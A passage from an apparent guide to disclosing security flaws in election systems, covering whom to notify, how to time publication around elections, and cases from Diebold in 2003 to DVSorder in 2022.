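California law should have provided a second route. It requires vendors to notify the secretary of state and every local office that uses a system within 30 days of learning of a defect, and the secretary of state must then inform the EAC. Jerdonek (2023), a member of the commission, drew its attention to this rule in *DVSorder privacy flaw and CA Elections Code Sec. 19215* and calculated that Dominion should have told San Francisco by September 22. Dominion might reply that it wrote to customers on September 9, but that notice did not describe a defect. It could also argue that the flaw did not meet the law's definition of a "defect". A finder can make such arguments harder by citing the law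 in the first letter to the vendor and keeping proof of the date.

A simpler remedy for the unanswered contact form is security.txt, a file that websites can publish at a standard address to tell researchers where to send reports. The file costs almost nothing, but someone still has to read the reports. Halderman recommended it to the commission, and *Meeting with SF Chief Information Security Officer (CISO) Michael Makstman* (Jerdonek, 2023) records that by November 2023 the city was already working on one for all its departments.

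### Minnesota

Minnesota's secretary of state responded the day the researchers published. According to the secretary's *Office Statement on Additional Steps to Protect Ballot Privacy* (2022), six counties used the affected scanners, and none had used the feature that produces the vulnerable records. The office was working directly with those counties to make sure they knew about the flaw and the precautions. The legislature later changed the law so that local offices could withhold ballot records likely to link votes to voters.

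Minnesota's case was easy, with only six counties to call and no published records to withdraw, but its officials also knew which counties had the scanners and accepted that it was their job to tell them. California's officials were given the name of an affected city but did not do the same. Local precautions like these mattered for a long time, because the EAC did not certify Dominion's software fix until March 2023 and Georgia put off installing it until after the 2024 election.

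### CISA and the information-sharing center since 2025

CISA has far fewer people working on elections than it had in 2022. The Trump administration cut about 1,000 of the agency's staff, according to ABC News' *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan comes* (2026). Most of those who worked on election security resigned or lost their jobs in 2025. OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025) described CISA as largely absent from that November's elections in several states. Firstpost reported that CISA had told California in September it would leave a task force that supported county offices.

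CISA became more active in the summer of 2026. In August it held a call with state officials. Landers and Adams described the call as one of the agency's first broad efforts to reach them before the midterms, in *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away*. On September 24 CISA published an election security plan and a list of services. *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Arizona still planned to accept federal help on election day. West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, Kris Warner, said that CISA had kept checking the state's websites throughout. But the day before the vote, the New York Times expected the agency to be "largely absent", according to Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

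These accounts mostly concern CISA's election services, such as security tests and briefings. The agency still takes vulnerability reports and promotes coordinated disclosure. A finder may therefore get CISA to publish an advisory, but should not count on the agency to reach county clerks. CISA refused to help with DVSorder in 2022, when it had far more election staff.

The Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC), which used to carry warnings to local offices, has shrunk too. It began after Russia's interference in the 2016 election and offered free security tools and alerts. It had more than 3,500 members by August 2024, according to CISA's *Election Infrastructure Subsector Specific Plan 2024 Status Update* (2024). The administration ended its federal funding in 2025, and it now depends on fees from states and counties. By June 2026 it had less than 20%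 of its former membership, according to LAist's *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections*. Based on the 2024 count, that is roughly 700 members at most.

In an April 2026 spending law, Congress directed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, to restore the money. Two senior Democrats, Padilla and Morelle (2026), complained in September that DHS had not done so. The center's warnings no longer reach most of the offices it once served. The offices left out probably include many small ones, which are least able to pay and least likely to hear of a flaw another way.

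Some officials have also stopped trusting federal agencies with information about weaknesses in their election systems. Matt Crane, a former Republican clerk who leads the association of Colorado's county clerks, told NPR that he discourages his members from sharing it. In June 2025 hackers broke into an Arizona website for political candidates. Secretary of State Adrian Fontes, a Democrat, delayed telling CISA because his office had lost confidence that it would "collaborate in good faith", according to *Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden* (Norden, 2026). Paul Lux, a Republican election supervisor in Florida, complained that the agency was hard to reach: "try calling somebody at CISA and see who answers the phone".

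A report to CISA that names a county's weakness gives DHS information that the county might have refused to share. Political appointees at DHS have already asked CISA, without success, to hack a voting machine and keep the flaws from the vendor. A finder can still ask CISA for an advisory, but should tell the vendor and the affected states on the same day, so that no single agency controls the report. The copy for CISA can describe the product without naming counties.

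Reporting to the EAC does not avoid this problem. The EAC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers only the commission's own websites. For other systems with no contact of their own, the policy refers researchers to a DHS reporting form on CERT/CC's website. The EAC can still send an advisory to officials, as it did in 2022, but it may share what it receives with CISA.

### Substitutes for the federal channels

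Norden, who directs the Brennan Center's work on elections, described several replacements to a forum of House Democrats in April 2026. Former CISA staff helped set up the Election Security Exchange, which sends threat analysis and plain-language advice to any election official who subscribes. At least 13 states had bought statewide memberships in the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which serves all kinds of government bodies. At least ten belonged to a separate network, the Joint Cybersecurity Operations Command Center, through which state technology officials share intelligence directly with one another.

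Statewide membership is the most promising of these for notification, since one alert could in principle reach every election office in a state, but some offices do not know they are covered. Marci Andino, who runs the EI-ISAC, told NPR that her organisation struggles to reach offices whose states have already paid for their membership. For the 2026 midterms, the EI-ISAC planned an online situation room where members could report problems to each other on election day, with nobody from DHS present. That would help spread news of an attack, but election day is too late to start warning offices about a flaw.

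Most of these groups pass warnings to officials and are not set up to take a report from a stranger, test it, negotiate with the vendor and publish an advisory, as CISA did for the ImageCast X. An outside researcher usually needs a member, such as a state security officer, to send the alert. Norden concedes that no state or private group can replace federal intelligence about foreign threats or the government's ability to share information nationwide. In the Brennan Center's 2026 survey, only 6% of local officials thought state and local help had fully made up for the federal cuts.

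The Center for Internet Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program (VDP)* listed election offices that accepted vulnerability reports, including the one in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, and linked to each office's rules for testing. The list predates the funding cuts, so a finder should confirm that an office still takes part before relying on its promises.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a technology policy non-profit in Washington, is another possible intermediary. Before sending it any details, a finder should ask whether it will contact vendors, how many local offices it can reach and who else will see the report. Officials who distrust DHS may find a private group more acceptable, and the center's staff may know whom to call. But it cannot approve a fix or order a county to install one, and vendors can ignore it. It would therefore be useful to notify in addition to state officials,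 but not instead of them.

The vendors' group at IT-ISAC can help when several companies share a flawed component. But it answers to those companies, so a finder who uses it should also write to each one.

### Reaching hundreds of offices

Chen and van der Ham-de Vos reviewed 15 large disclosure and notification projects from the previous decade or so, most of which concerned websites and internet equipment. In most of the projects that relied on mass email, recipients fixed only about 2% to 30% of the affected systems. Recipients fixed 57% in a project that warned operators about Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software, but the researchers sent those emails three weeks after the flaw received worldwide publicity and left out many devices whose owners probably could not fix them.

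Personal contact worked better. In one project, 76% of website owners who received a posted letter fixed a privacy problem, compared with 34% of those who received an email. The letters took much more work, and the result may not hold in other countries. An internet provider did even better by restricting its customers' connections until they acted, but a researcher has no such power over a county.

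The review advises against using mass email to notify operators of vulnerable systems. It also found that national response teams often cannot reach large numbers of operators. It finds more promise in the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for known flaws and alerts the organisations responsible. Shadowserver could help with an exposed registration website, but it cannot detect a ballot scanner that never connects to the internet.

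Researchers in these projects often had to guess who owned an internet address, but a finder who writes to election offices can look up a county clerk's name, postal address and public telephone number. A small team can manage a few hundred letters and calls. The review recommends a short plain-text message from a recognised organisation's address, with the details on a web page. The first message should leave out anything that would do harm if it reached the wrong person.

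### The order of contact in the United States

Before contacting anyone, the finder should finish the legal review and list every place that uses the product, including territories and other countries. Verified Voting's records and the lists of approved systems kept by the EAC and each state are good starting points. An AI model can speed up the search, but a person should check every address, because a mistake could reveal the flaw to a stranger. For a new flaw in a voting system, the finder would then send notices in this order.

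1. Send the vendor the full technical report and a draft customer notice, through the channel in its disclosure policy. Cite any state law that requires it to warn customers.
2. Write to a coordinator on the same day and ask for a decision within about a week. CERT/CC is the better choice if several vendors may be affected. In one of the projects that Chen and van der Ham-de Vos reviewed, a flaw in Wi-Fi security, the researchers began with at least six vendors and CERT/CC's platform raised the number to 84. CERT/CC works closely with CISA, so a finder who is worried about DHS should ask how it will share the report.
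3. Tell the EAC on the same day if the system has federal certification, since it will have to approve the fix.
4. Write to the election director and the chief information security officer of every affected state and territory once the vendor has had a few days to respond. Do not wait for a federal agency to make the introduction. Name the counties concerned and ask the state to confirm that it has told them.
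5. Contact local offices directly wherever the state has not confirmed this, starting with the largest and with any that are about to do something irreversible, such as publishing ballot records. Ask the state's association of clerks and the EI-ISAC to send the same notice.
6. Tell the public, which will also reach the offices that every earlier message missed.

The vendor and the coordinator need the technical details. A county clerk usually needs to know only which equipment model is affected, what harm could result and what precaution to take, so the finder can warn hundreds of offices without giving each of them instructions for an attack.

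The list is shorter for an insecure local setting or a known flaw left unpatched, and the finder should usually call the local office first. If attackers are already using a flaw, the finder should simultaneously contact everyone who can act.

### Outside the United States

In a country with a single election commission, such as South Africa, one letter to the commission covers the last three official steps. The commission may also choose, approve and run the software. That makes a fast response easier, but nobody else has the power to act if the commission ignores the report. A finder there should therefore include the national computer security response team from the start. Such teams struggle to notify thousands of operators, but here they would need to press only one office. They still cannot always force cooperation. The review by Chen and van der Ham-de Vos includes two cases in which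 vendors refused to follow an agreed schedule even though a national team was coordinating.

Where the authorities have treated researchers as suspects, as India's did with Hari Prasad, a finder should speak to a lawyer first and may prefer to report through a coordinator in another country. The finder should also notify the vendor's foreign customers, since their systems may have the same flaw, as happened when a flaw in the Swiss system was also present in the one used by New South Wales. The finder should ask the vendor in the first letter which countries use the product. If the vendor does not answer, the finder should search public contracts and election commissions' websites.

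## Setting the publication date around an election

The finder should tell the vendor the planned publication date in the first letter. For most software, finders count forward from the day of the report, usually 90 days. For an election system they must also count back from polling day, because a date that is fair to the vendor may leave officials and voters no time to respond. The two counts are harder to reconcile now that AI companies and security teams are shortening their deadlines.

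### Deadlines from seven days to 180

From 2021, Google's Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the patch. Silvanovich announced in November 2026 that the team had dropped the extra 30 days. Planned cuts to the 90 days will leave a vendor that receives a report in mid-2028 with 30 days in all. Project Zero has occasionally made exceptions, including for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors, and intends to keep doing so.

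In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic shortened the time it waits before publishing flaws that its own models find. For reports made from January 1, 2027, it aims to publish critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and others after 45 days. Anthropic says it made the change because different people now find the same flaw more often.

If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. A vendor that is making progress can ask for 14 more days, or seven if attacks are under way. If a vendor has not replied within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in a coordinator. Anthropic generally publishes the full technical details 30 days after a patch appears, and may wait longer if the patch is unusually hard to deploy.

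These targets might not apply to a voting machine. Anthropic accepts that vendors cannot always fix hard-to-deploy software, such as critical infrastructure, in 30 or 45 days, and promises to work out a timeline with them. The US government has classed election systems as critical infrastructure since 2017. A finder who copies this exception should add a final date, or a slow vendor can keep negotiating. Anthropic itself has let deadlines pass. In November 2026, it still had not published some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

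Election vendors' disclosure policies tend to start from 90 days. In 2020 ES&S asked researchers to keep a flaw confidential until the company had fixed it or at least 90 days had passed. Clear Ballot, a smaller vendor, aims to fix flaws within 90 days "if possible". Some policies at the 2023 research forum went past 120 days for an unpatched flaw, which IT-ISAC attributed partly to state and federal certification. Researchers should ask the vendor what counts as "fixed", because it may include a patch that the EAC has not approved, or an approved patch that no county has installed.

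Some election offices follow a similar timescale. The Idaho Secretary of State receives reports through the EI-ISAC, which promises to validate a flaw within five business days of receiving the necessary information. The finder may then wait up to 120 days for an update on the repair.

The longest fixed period is in the SECURE IT Act, the stalled bill in the U.S. Congress. Researchers in its pilot programme would have to keep a flaw confidential for 180 days after reporting it. The EAC would have 90 days to review a fix, and if it missed that deadline, the fix would count as certified. This rule would stop a slow review from blocking a fix, but it could also allow software that the EAC had not finished checking into voting machines. The rule would not bind states that run their own tests.

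A vendor that took 90 days to write a fix could therefore get it approved on the last day of confidentiality, before any county had installed it. The bill makes no exception for an approaching election or for a flaw that attackers are using. Its most useful provision here would require the vendor to send officials a fix or a mitigation for any critical or high-severity flaw, but it sets no deadline.

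### Why approval can take longer than the repair

In the DVSorder case, certification took much longer than writing the fix. By October 4, 2022, 43 days after the researchers' first call, Dominion had written a software change and submitted it for federal certification. The EAC certified it more than five months later, on March 16, 2023.

Dominion could probably have shortened the review by using the EAC's route for minor changes, which Crimmins and colleagues point out is open to security patches. It instead put the fix into Democracy Suite 5.17, a major update, so the fix had to wait for the review of everything else in it. A vendor may have sensible reasons to combine changes, since it pays for the testing and counties would rather install one update than two, but an urgent repair then has to wait for the slowest part of the update.

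Even the shorter route might not have protected the 2022 midterms. Dominion submitted the fix only 35 days before election day, and technicians would still have had to install it by hand. Officials also did not know the fix existed. Neither Dominion's October notice nor the EAC's original *Vulnerability Advisory* (2022) mentioned it, though the EAC later added a preface disclosing that a laboratory was testing it. Vendors should give officials this information early, because an office that knows a fix is months away has more reason to take precautions now.

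Vendors had long complained about certification. At an EAC hearing in August 2019, Chris Wlaschin of ES&S warned that disclosure programmes "won't work unless the testing and certification process is modified". According to CyberScoop's *Voting-machine companies are thinking about vulnerability disclosure, bug bounty programs*, the head of the EAC's testing programme planned a working group on the problem. But the DVSorder case suggests that vendors do not always use the faster process they already have.

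How long an update takes to install depends on how a state votes. A state where every in-person voter uses a ballot-marking device has many times as many machines to update as one where most people mark paper by hand. Crimmins and colleagues recommend that vendors issue small security patches for every version still in use, and that states budget for an update every year. Staff would then know how to install an urgent patch when it arrived, and a finder could predict when a fix might reach the machines.

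A short deadline cannot speed up a laboratory, and it may backfire. Some software vendors told Project Zero that companies faced with a deadline they can't meet may give up trying. Voting-machine vendors could easily react the same way to a 30-day deadline for a certified fix. A finder can instead ask them for a tested precaution and a clear notice to customers, which they can deliver in 30 days.

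### A critical flaw reported in July 2028

Suppose a researcher reports a critical flaw in a federally certified ballot scanner on July 5, 2028, 125 days before the presidential election on November 7. The flaw would let someone who opened a cover and reached a port replace the scanner's software. The vendor works as fast as Dominion did and submits a fix on day 43. Suppose also that Congress has by then passed the 90-day limit on reviews, which is not yet law.

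| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July 5 | 0 | The finder reports the flaw |
| August 4 | 30 | Project Zero's deadline and Anthropic's target for a critical flaw |
| August 9 | 35 | Last day to submit a fix if a 90-day review is to end by election day |
| August 17 | 43 | The vendor submits its fix |
| August 18 | 44 | Anthropic's target with a 14-day extension |
| September 23 | 80 | Deadline for states to send ballots to military and overseas voters |
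| October 3 | 90 | Customary deadline |
| November 2 | 120 | Some election vendors may still ask for silence after this date |
| November 7 | 125 | Election day |
| November 15 | 133 | The 90-day review ends |
| January 1, 2029 | 180 | Confidentiality under the SECURE IT Act ends |
| January 27, 2029 | 206 | Certification, if the review takes as long as it did for DVSorder |

The approved fix arrives eight days after the election. If the vendor had submitted it on August 9, the 90-day review would have ended on election day, too late for counties to install it. For the review to end by September 23, when the first ballots go out, the vendor would have had to submit the fix by June 25, ten days before it learned of the flaw. Only the route for minor changes could plausibly deliver new software in time, and a repair to how a scanner loads its software might not qualify.

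Officials can do much to protect the scanners without new software, because the attacker has to reach a port. In July the vendor can tell states which cover to protect. Counties can then order numbered seals that show tampering and require two people to be present whenever anyone opens a scanner. In August they can add a page to their poll-worker training that shows what a broken seal looks like and whom to call. During pre-election testing in September and October, they can check that each scanner runs the certified software before they seal it.

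On election day, poll workers can compare the seal numbers with the log when they open and close the polls. If a seal is broken, they can set the scanner aside as evidence and count its ballots by hand. Afterwards, officials can audit a larger sample of paper ballots than usual, in case an insider had spare seals. These steps do not change the certified software, so they should not need federal approval, although state law may limit what a county can change.

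This timetable makes the customary deadline a poor choice. By October 3, the first ballots have gone out and many offices have trained their poll workers, yet an attacker still has five weeks to use what the finder publishes. On August 4, officials still have three months before the election. The finder could publish a warning then that names the affected model, describes the possible harm and lists precautions, and hold back the technical details until counties have installed the fix. If the vendor needs longer to test a precaution, an extension to August 18 would do little harm, whereas another two weeks in October would use up two-fifths of the time left before the election.

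In 2028, a 90-day deadline falls in the last 30 days before the vote if the finder reports between July 10 and August 9, and after the vote if the report comes later. A finder who normally waits 90 days should check where the deadline falls before sending the first letter, because moving an announced deadline to an earlier date will look like a broken promise.

### iVote in 2015, a flaw found during voting

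Some finders have only days to act. In March 2015, four years before the Swiss flaw turned up in iVote, New South Wales let people with disabilities and people who said they would be out of the state on election day use the system to vote online. Voting opened on March 16 and closed with the ordinary polls on March 28. In *The New South Wales iVote System*, Halderman and Teague (2015) describe examining it uninvited during those two weeks. They read the code that the site sent to every visitor and tested their ideas on a practice version that the electoral commission had opened to the public. They did not go past the login page of the real system.

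The commission had configured its main server well, but the voting page also loaded a web analytics tool from another company's server, which still accepted weak encryption dating from the 1990s. An attacker on the network between a voter and that server could have replaced the tool with code that changed the vote. The researchers confirmed this on their own practice ballots.

The researchers reported the weakness to Australia's national computer emergency response team at about 2 p.m. on Friday, March 20, and the team told the commission. The commission disabled the analysis tool around midday on Saturday. The researchers then published a technical account and an article for general readers, with a week of voting left. People who had not yet voted could choose another method, and those who had voted online could replace their vote by voting again.

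The commission could act within a day because it controlled the server and only had to switch something off. It had already suspended iVote for six hours that week, after 19,000 people had voted on a ballot that left two parties out of one section. A county with a flawed scanner has no comparable option. Even with this quick repair, about 66,000 votes were cast while the system was vulnerable. The last seat in the state's upper house was decided by 3,177 votes, less than 5% of that number. The researchers found no evidence of an attack, but nobody could rule one out.

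Halderman and Teague also knew that the same outside server was vulnerable to Logjam, a flaw in web encryption that Halderman had helped to discover. Logjam affected all the popular browsers, and browser makers were still working on it in confidence. It did not become public until May 20. Disabling the tool happened to remove that danger too. Otherwise the researchers would have had to break the Logjam embargo or leave voters exposed. A finder in that position can ask the election office to stop using a component without explaining every reason.

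The researchers warn that a last-minute fix can introduce new flaws, as one did in an internet voting system in Washington, D.C., or conceal an attempt at fraud. Switching off an unnecessary part of the system is much safer than installing new code during a vote.

### Cylance's video in 2016

On Friday, November 4, 2016, four days before the US presidential election, the security company Cylance released a video of an attack on the Sequoia AVC Edge Mk1, a touchscreen voting machine. Cylance's researchers replaced the machine's software, altered the totals and changed the display so that a vote for one candidate went to another. Hackett (2016) reported the demonstration that evening in *Watch This Security Researcher Hack a Voting Machine*.

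Cylance withheld the details of the attack from the public and said it had given them, with suggested mitigations, to government authorities and Sequoia. But Dominion had acquired Sequoia's products in 2010 and was by then the machine's vendor. Cylance also said 8,170,477 registered voters would use the machine, which probably exaggerated the danger. Computerworld reported that Florida and Colorado used it in only a few places, for voters with disabilities, and Pennsylvania in one county. Nevada used it statewide and Wisconsin used it widely, but both states audited their results.

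The company said in its defence that its researchers had made the discovery that week, in three or four days, and that officials could still reduce the risk before Tuesday. Ryan Smith, its vice president of research, added that poll workers might not realise what a broken seal meant and that people pay attention to voting machines just before an election. He said experts had discussed such weaknesses for years "and we still haven't done anything about it".

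Joe Kiniry, who ran an election technology company, called the demonstration "not new and badly timed". Researchers had described the weakness in California's 2007 review. Russia was trying to raise doubts about the election, according to US intelligence agencies, and Donald Trump was telling supporters that it might be rigged. Douglas Jones, a computer scientist at the University of Iowa, pointed out that the attack required physical access to each machine, so it had little to do with foreign hackers. He thought it would be devastating if a corrupt local party organisation used it, which was a reason to replace the machines but not to announce the attack that Friday.

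The most detailed criticism, in TrustTheVote's *More on CyberScoop Coverage of Voting Machine Vulnerabilities*, concerned what officials could do. John Sebes, the election technology project's chief technology officer, explained that local officials may not patch a certified system themselves. They must also test every machine before the election and may not use one that has failed. Even an approved change four days before the vote would have left a machine unusable on election day. Sebes concluded that disclosure four weeks ahead would have been equally impractical.

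Sebes was right about software but overlooked Cylance's other suggestions. The company had told officials to watch the machines' ports, check the seals and look for error messages, all of which a polling place could do with four days' notice. But a video for the general public was an unreliable way to get those instructions to poll workers. Cylance could have sent a one-page notice to the 13 states that used the machine and released the video a few weeks later. Voters would have lost very little from the delay, because the weakness had been public for nine years.

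### The case for and against a pre-election blackout

Cases like Cylance's lead some officials and vendors to favour a blackout, a period before each election in which nobody publishes a new flaw. They argue that in the last weeks before a vote, attackers can use the information but officials cannot install a fix. The delay is also short, and it lets officials run the election instead of answering questions about a flaw they cannot repair. In its guide for election administrators, CISA argues more broadly that when a manufacturer does not know about a flaw, it needs a chance to find mitigations before the public hears of it, because such a flaw can harm nearly every user of the product. CISA adds that offices can fix ordinary vulnerabilities, including their own configuration mistakes, without any delay in publication.

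A general blackout would be hard to apply in the United States, where an election is nearly always coming up somewhere. In a presidential year, states hold primaries from the winter until September, often on the same machines. A 90-day blackout before each primary and the general election would cover most of the year. Vendors could also delay their replies until the blackout began.

Some harm can only be prevented before the vote, such as the release of ballot records that the DVSorder flaw made unsafe to publish. Crimmins and colleagues disclosed the flaw 25 days before the 2022 midterms because patches could take years and somebody else might already have found it. Officials could not have responded quietly, because counties would have had to alter data files that election sceptics were watching closely, and then explain why.

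The researchers also worried that news about Dominion would feed conspiracy theories. They decided that hiding a real flaw with the help of the company and the government would be worse, because it might seem to confirm a conspiracy. Researchers at the University of Washington later found that conspiracy theories citing DVSorder gained little traction. This shows that a finder can publish close to an election without causing a panic. But it is only one case, and the flaw could not change votes, so a flaw in vote counting might cause a much stronger reaction.

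Keeping a weakness secret for a long time can also lead to a leak just before an election. Freedom to Tinker's *Unsealing the Halderman report would be Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure* (2023) discussed a study of Georgia's Dominion touchscreens that a federal court had sealed. By May 2023, the vendor had held the study for more than 500 days, and dozens of people had read it, including lawyers in two lawsuits and staff at CISA and the EAC. The post warned that a leak close to November 2024 could become a political tool for undermining confidence in the election. The court unsealed the study in June 2023, which gave officials nearly 17 months to respond before the election.

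The argument for silence is strongest when the vote is days away, few people know about the flaw, and nobody outside the election offices can do anything useful. A blackout would also prevent disclosure in cases like DVSorder and iVote, where people could still protect themselves.

### Choosing the date

A finder deciding whether to publish before polling day should consider whether officials or voters could reduce the harm by then, and whether they would need a public announcement to do so. The finder should always send the private reports immediately, even on the eve of a vote, because an office that cannot repair a machine can still monitor it, preserve its logs and plan a larger hand count.

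| Situation | When to tell the public | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Officials can act, and the finder can reach all of them privately | As soon as they have acted | iVote, 2015 |
| Officials can act but are too many to reach privately, or voters must act themselves | Before the vote, as early as possible | DVSorder, 2022 |
| Nobody can act in time, or a private notice is enough and the public can add nothing | After the vote, on a date set in advance | Cylance, 2016, as it should have been |
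| Attackers are using the flaw, or its details have leaked | At once, with whatever precautions exist | Any system |

The finder may not know whether a county can hand-count its ballots or change its seals, because that depends on staff and state law. State election directors can usually answer within a few days. Some may want to avoid bad publicity and say that nothing can be done, so the finder should ask about a specific precaution and consult directors in more than one state.

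If the finder agrees to wait until after the vote, the vendor should report its progress in the meantime. In a 2016 survey that CISA cites, as many as half of researchers had considered publishing before a fix because they were frustrated with a system's owner. The finder should put the new publication date in writing before polling day, so that neither side can choose it based on who won.

The publication date needs some care because an election continues after the polls close. Officials may count and check ballots for weeks, and a losing candidate may have only a few days to ask for a recount. If the flaw could have changed a close result, the finder should publish in time for the candidates to request a check of the paper ballots. Otherwise, the finder can wait until officials have certified the count.

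## When the vendor or the election office does not fix the flaw

A finder can report a flaw to the right people, set a sensible deadline and still see no repair. The vendor may dispute the finding, threaten to sue, stop replying or repair only part of the problem. Or the vendor may finish a fix that the election office never installs. The finder has to work out which of these is happening, because each calls for pressure on different people.

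| Response | Sign | What the finder should do |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | The vendor disputes the conditions of the test but does not repeat it | Ask a customer or coordinator to have someone neutral repeat the test on the current version |
| Legal threat | A lawyer or executive writes about licences, copyright or trade secrets instead of the flaw | Stop testing, keep all records, answer through a lawyer and leave the publication date unchanged |
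| Silence | The vendor does not reply, or acknowledges the report and then lets the finder's dates pass | Send one dated reminder, then go to a coordinator and the certifier |
| Partial fix | The vendor's notice covers fewer flaws or versions than the report did | Ask what remains, test the fix if possible and tell customers about the gap |
| Fix never installed | An approved version exists, but offices still run the old one | Turn from the vendor to whoever controls the budget and schedule, and ask for precautions in the meantime |

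### Diebold's rebuttal and its copyright notices

In 2003, when 37 states used Diebold voting systems, the source code for one of the company's touchscreen machines, the AccuVote-TS, appeared on the internet. Four computer scientists from Johns Hopkins and Rice universities read nearly 50,000 lines of the code and released their findings that July. Their paper, *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* (Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues, 2004), reported that a voter could forge the card that unlocks the machine and vote many times without leaving a trace. A poll worker could change votes or link them to the people who cast them.

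Diebold answered within two days. It objected in its *Technical Response To The Johns Hopkins Study* (2003) that the researchers had examined an earlier version of the software, on a device and an operating system it was not designed for, and knew little about the procedures around it. Diebold also argued that its terminals had no internet connection and that a home-made card would be hard to produce, according to Washington Technology's *Hopkins, Diebold argue over voting machine security flaws* (2003). In August, Diebold responded to the disclosure that one of the researchers, Avi Rubin, had held a financial interest and an advisory post at a competitor, VoteHere. The company said it was "shocked and disappointed" in its *Response To JHU Prof's Disclosure With VoteHere* (2003).

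Some of this was fair. The researchers had a snapshot of the code from April 2002 and none of the code for the office software that adds up results. Readers also deserved to know about Rubin's tie from the start. But customers could check the technical objections and had reason to, since Maryland planned to buy $55.6 million worth of the machines. Within a month, Maryland's governor had commissioned a review, and North Dakota had taken voting machines out of its equipment plan to allow a pause, as The Washington Times (2003) reported.

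According to Kohno and colleagues, analysts hired by Maryland and Ohio supported the researchers' findings and showed that many of the flaws remained in recent versions of Diebold's system, including the machines Maryland had just bought. One Maryland team altered voter cards to let a person vote more than once in a mock election. Ohio's reviewers found serious flaws in machines from each of the four biggest vendors, according to Democracy Now!'s *New Study Faults Electronic Voting Machines in Ohio* (2003). These results did more to settle the dispute than further argument between Diebold and the researchers could have, because Diebold's own customers had ordered the tests.

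Diebold also used copyright law to try to get its internal emails taken offline. Someone had obtained thousands of them, including some about problems with the machines, and students and activists had posted them online. In autumn 2003 the company sent DMCA notices to colleges and internet providers, demanding that they remove the emails. A provider that removes material promptly is protected from liability, so many comply without judging the claim. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, replied on behalf of the news site IndyMedia that reposting the emails was fair use because it was meant to inform debate about elections and did not compete with anything Diebold sold (EFF, 2003).

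Two students at Swarthmore College and a non-profit internet provider sued Diebold. The company withdrew its threats before the end of the year, but the case continued. In *Online Policy Group v. Diebold* (2004), a federal judge ruled that publishing the emails about technical problems was so clearly fair use that Diebold had knowingly misrepresented its rights. The company paid $125,000 in damages and legal costs.

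The ruling makes a false copyright notice expensive, but it came about a year after the notices. A person who receives a notice can send a counter-notice, and the provider may then restore the material in 10 to 14 working days unless the original sender sues. That wait could be too long just before an election, so a finder should have a second host ready. The ruling did not excuse whoever took the emails.

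### Sequoia's threat and the court-ordered study

In New Jersey's presidential primary of February 2008, some Sequoia AVC Advantage machines printed inconsistent turnout figures. Sequoia blamed the way poll workers had operated the machines. Union County's clerk wanted an independent opinion and planned to send a machine to Edward Felten at Princeton. In March a Sequoia executive emailed Felten to say that the examination would breach the county's licence and that the company had hired lawyers to stop it. The county dropped the plan.

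The threat worked because the county, unlike Felten, had signed a contract with Sequoia, but a judge could override that contract. A state legislator and activists had been suing New Jersey since 2004 over its paperless machines, and a few months after the threat, the court ordered the state to give their experts machines and source code. A team led by Andrew Appel, also of Princeton, examined them that summer and showed that someone with access to a machine could install a vote-stealing program in about seven minutes by replacing a chip. The court released a redacted version of their report in October.

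New Jersey nevertheless kept the machines. In 2010 the judge declined to ban them but ordered further review and tighter security. A lawsuit can thus let a researcher proceed despite a vendor's threat and still not get the flaw fixed.

### The vendors' change of policy, 2018 to 2020

Vendors were still wary of uninvited testing a decade later. In August 2018 ES&S told a group of senators that open hacking events might help foreign intelligence services. By then, Congress was pressing the companies because of Russia's interference in the 2016 election. In early 2019 the vendors spent a day with executives from other industries that already worked with outside researchers. They then published a white paper through IT-ISAC, in which they called their support for coordinated disclosure "a significant turn in industry-wide thinking".

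The vendors also considered paying rewards for flaws in pollbooks, registration systems and results websites. They thought voting machines were less suitable, because putting one online for strangers to test would create new risks. In August 2020 ES&S announced its disclosure policy at Black Hat, a security conference, and other vendors published policies around the same time.

Vendors' policies of inviting reports made legal threats like Sequoia's less likely, since a company looks foolish suing over a report it invited. But such a policy does not make a vendor agree with a report or keep discussing it, as Dominion's silence over DVSorder showed, and it cannot make a state install a fix. The vendors conceded in their white paper that a disclosure programme has limited value if nobody can deploy the patches quickly and affordably.

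### The ImageCast X and the MITRE assessment

Georgia used Diebold touchscreens statewide until the end of 2019 without patching the flaws that California's review had exposed in 2007. It replaced them only after voters sued and a federal judge, Amy Totenberg, set a deadline. The state chose a Dominion system in which nearly everyone who votes in person uses an ImageCast X. The plaintiffs challenged that system too, and in September 2020 Totenberg let their experts test an ImageCast X.

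Halderman and Springall spent about 12 person-weeks on the machine and found weaknesses in nearly every part an attacker might reach. The worst could let malicious software spread from a county's central computer to all its touchscreens. They filed their report under seal on July 1, 2021. Georgia's lawyers received it that day, but Dominion did not receive it until December, under a court order, and CISA did not receive it until February 2022. Most other states that used the machine learned of the flaws from CISA's advisory, eleven months after the report. The seal kept the details from attackers, but also from Dominion, the only company that could write a fix, for five months. An expert working under a court order should ask at the start for permission to tell the vendor and a coordinator.

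CISA recommended prompt precautions and advised against Georgia's method of counting, in which scanners read a barcode that voters cannot check. *Voting software in some states is vulnerable to hacking* (Brumback, 2022) reported the state's reply from Gabriel Sterling, then deputy secretary of state. He called Halderman's claims "exaggerated" and said existing safeguards made an attack extremely unlikely. He cited CISA's advisory and a report that Dominion had commissioned.

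Dominion had hired MITRE in March 2022 to respond to the findings. MITRE judged the attacks "operationally infeasible", but it had no access to the equipment or software and so could not test anything. It also assumed, as it stated on the first page of its report, that officials kept strict and effective control over both.

Halderman replied that this was known to be false in Georgia. In early 2021, officials in Coffee County repeatedly gave outsiders access to the election equipment over several weeks, and copies of the state's voting software then circulated widely. The county's next election director described finding the equipment in a room with an unlocked door to the outside. More than 25 security experts asked MITRE to retract its assessment.

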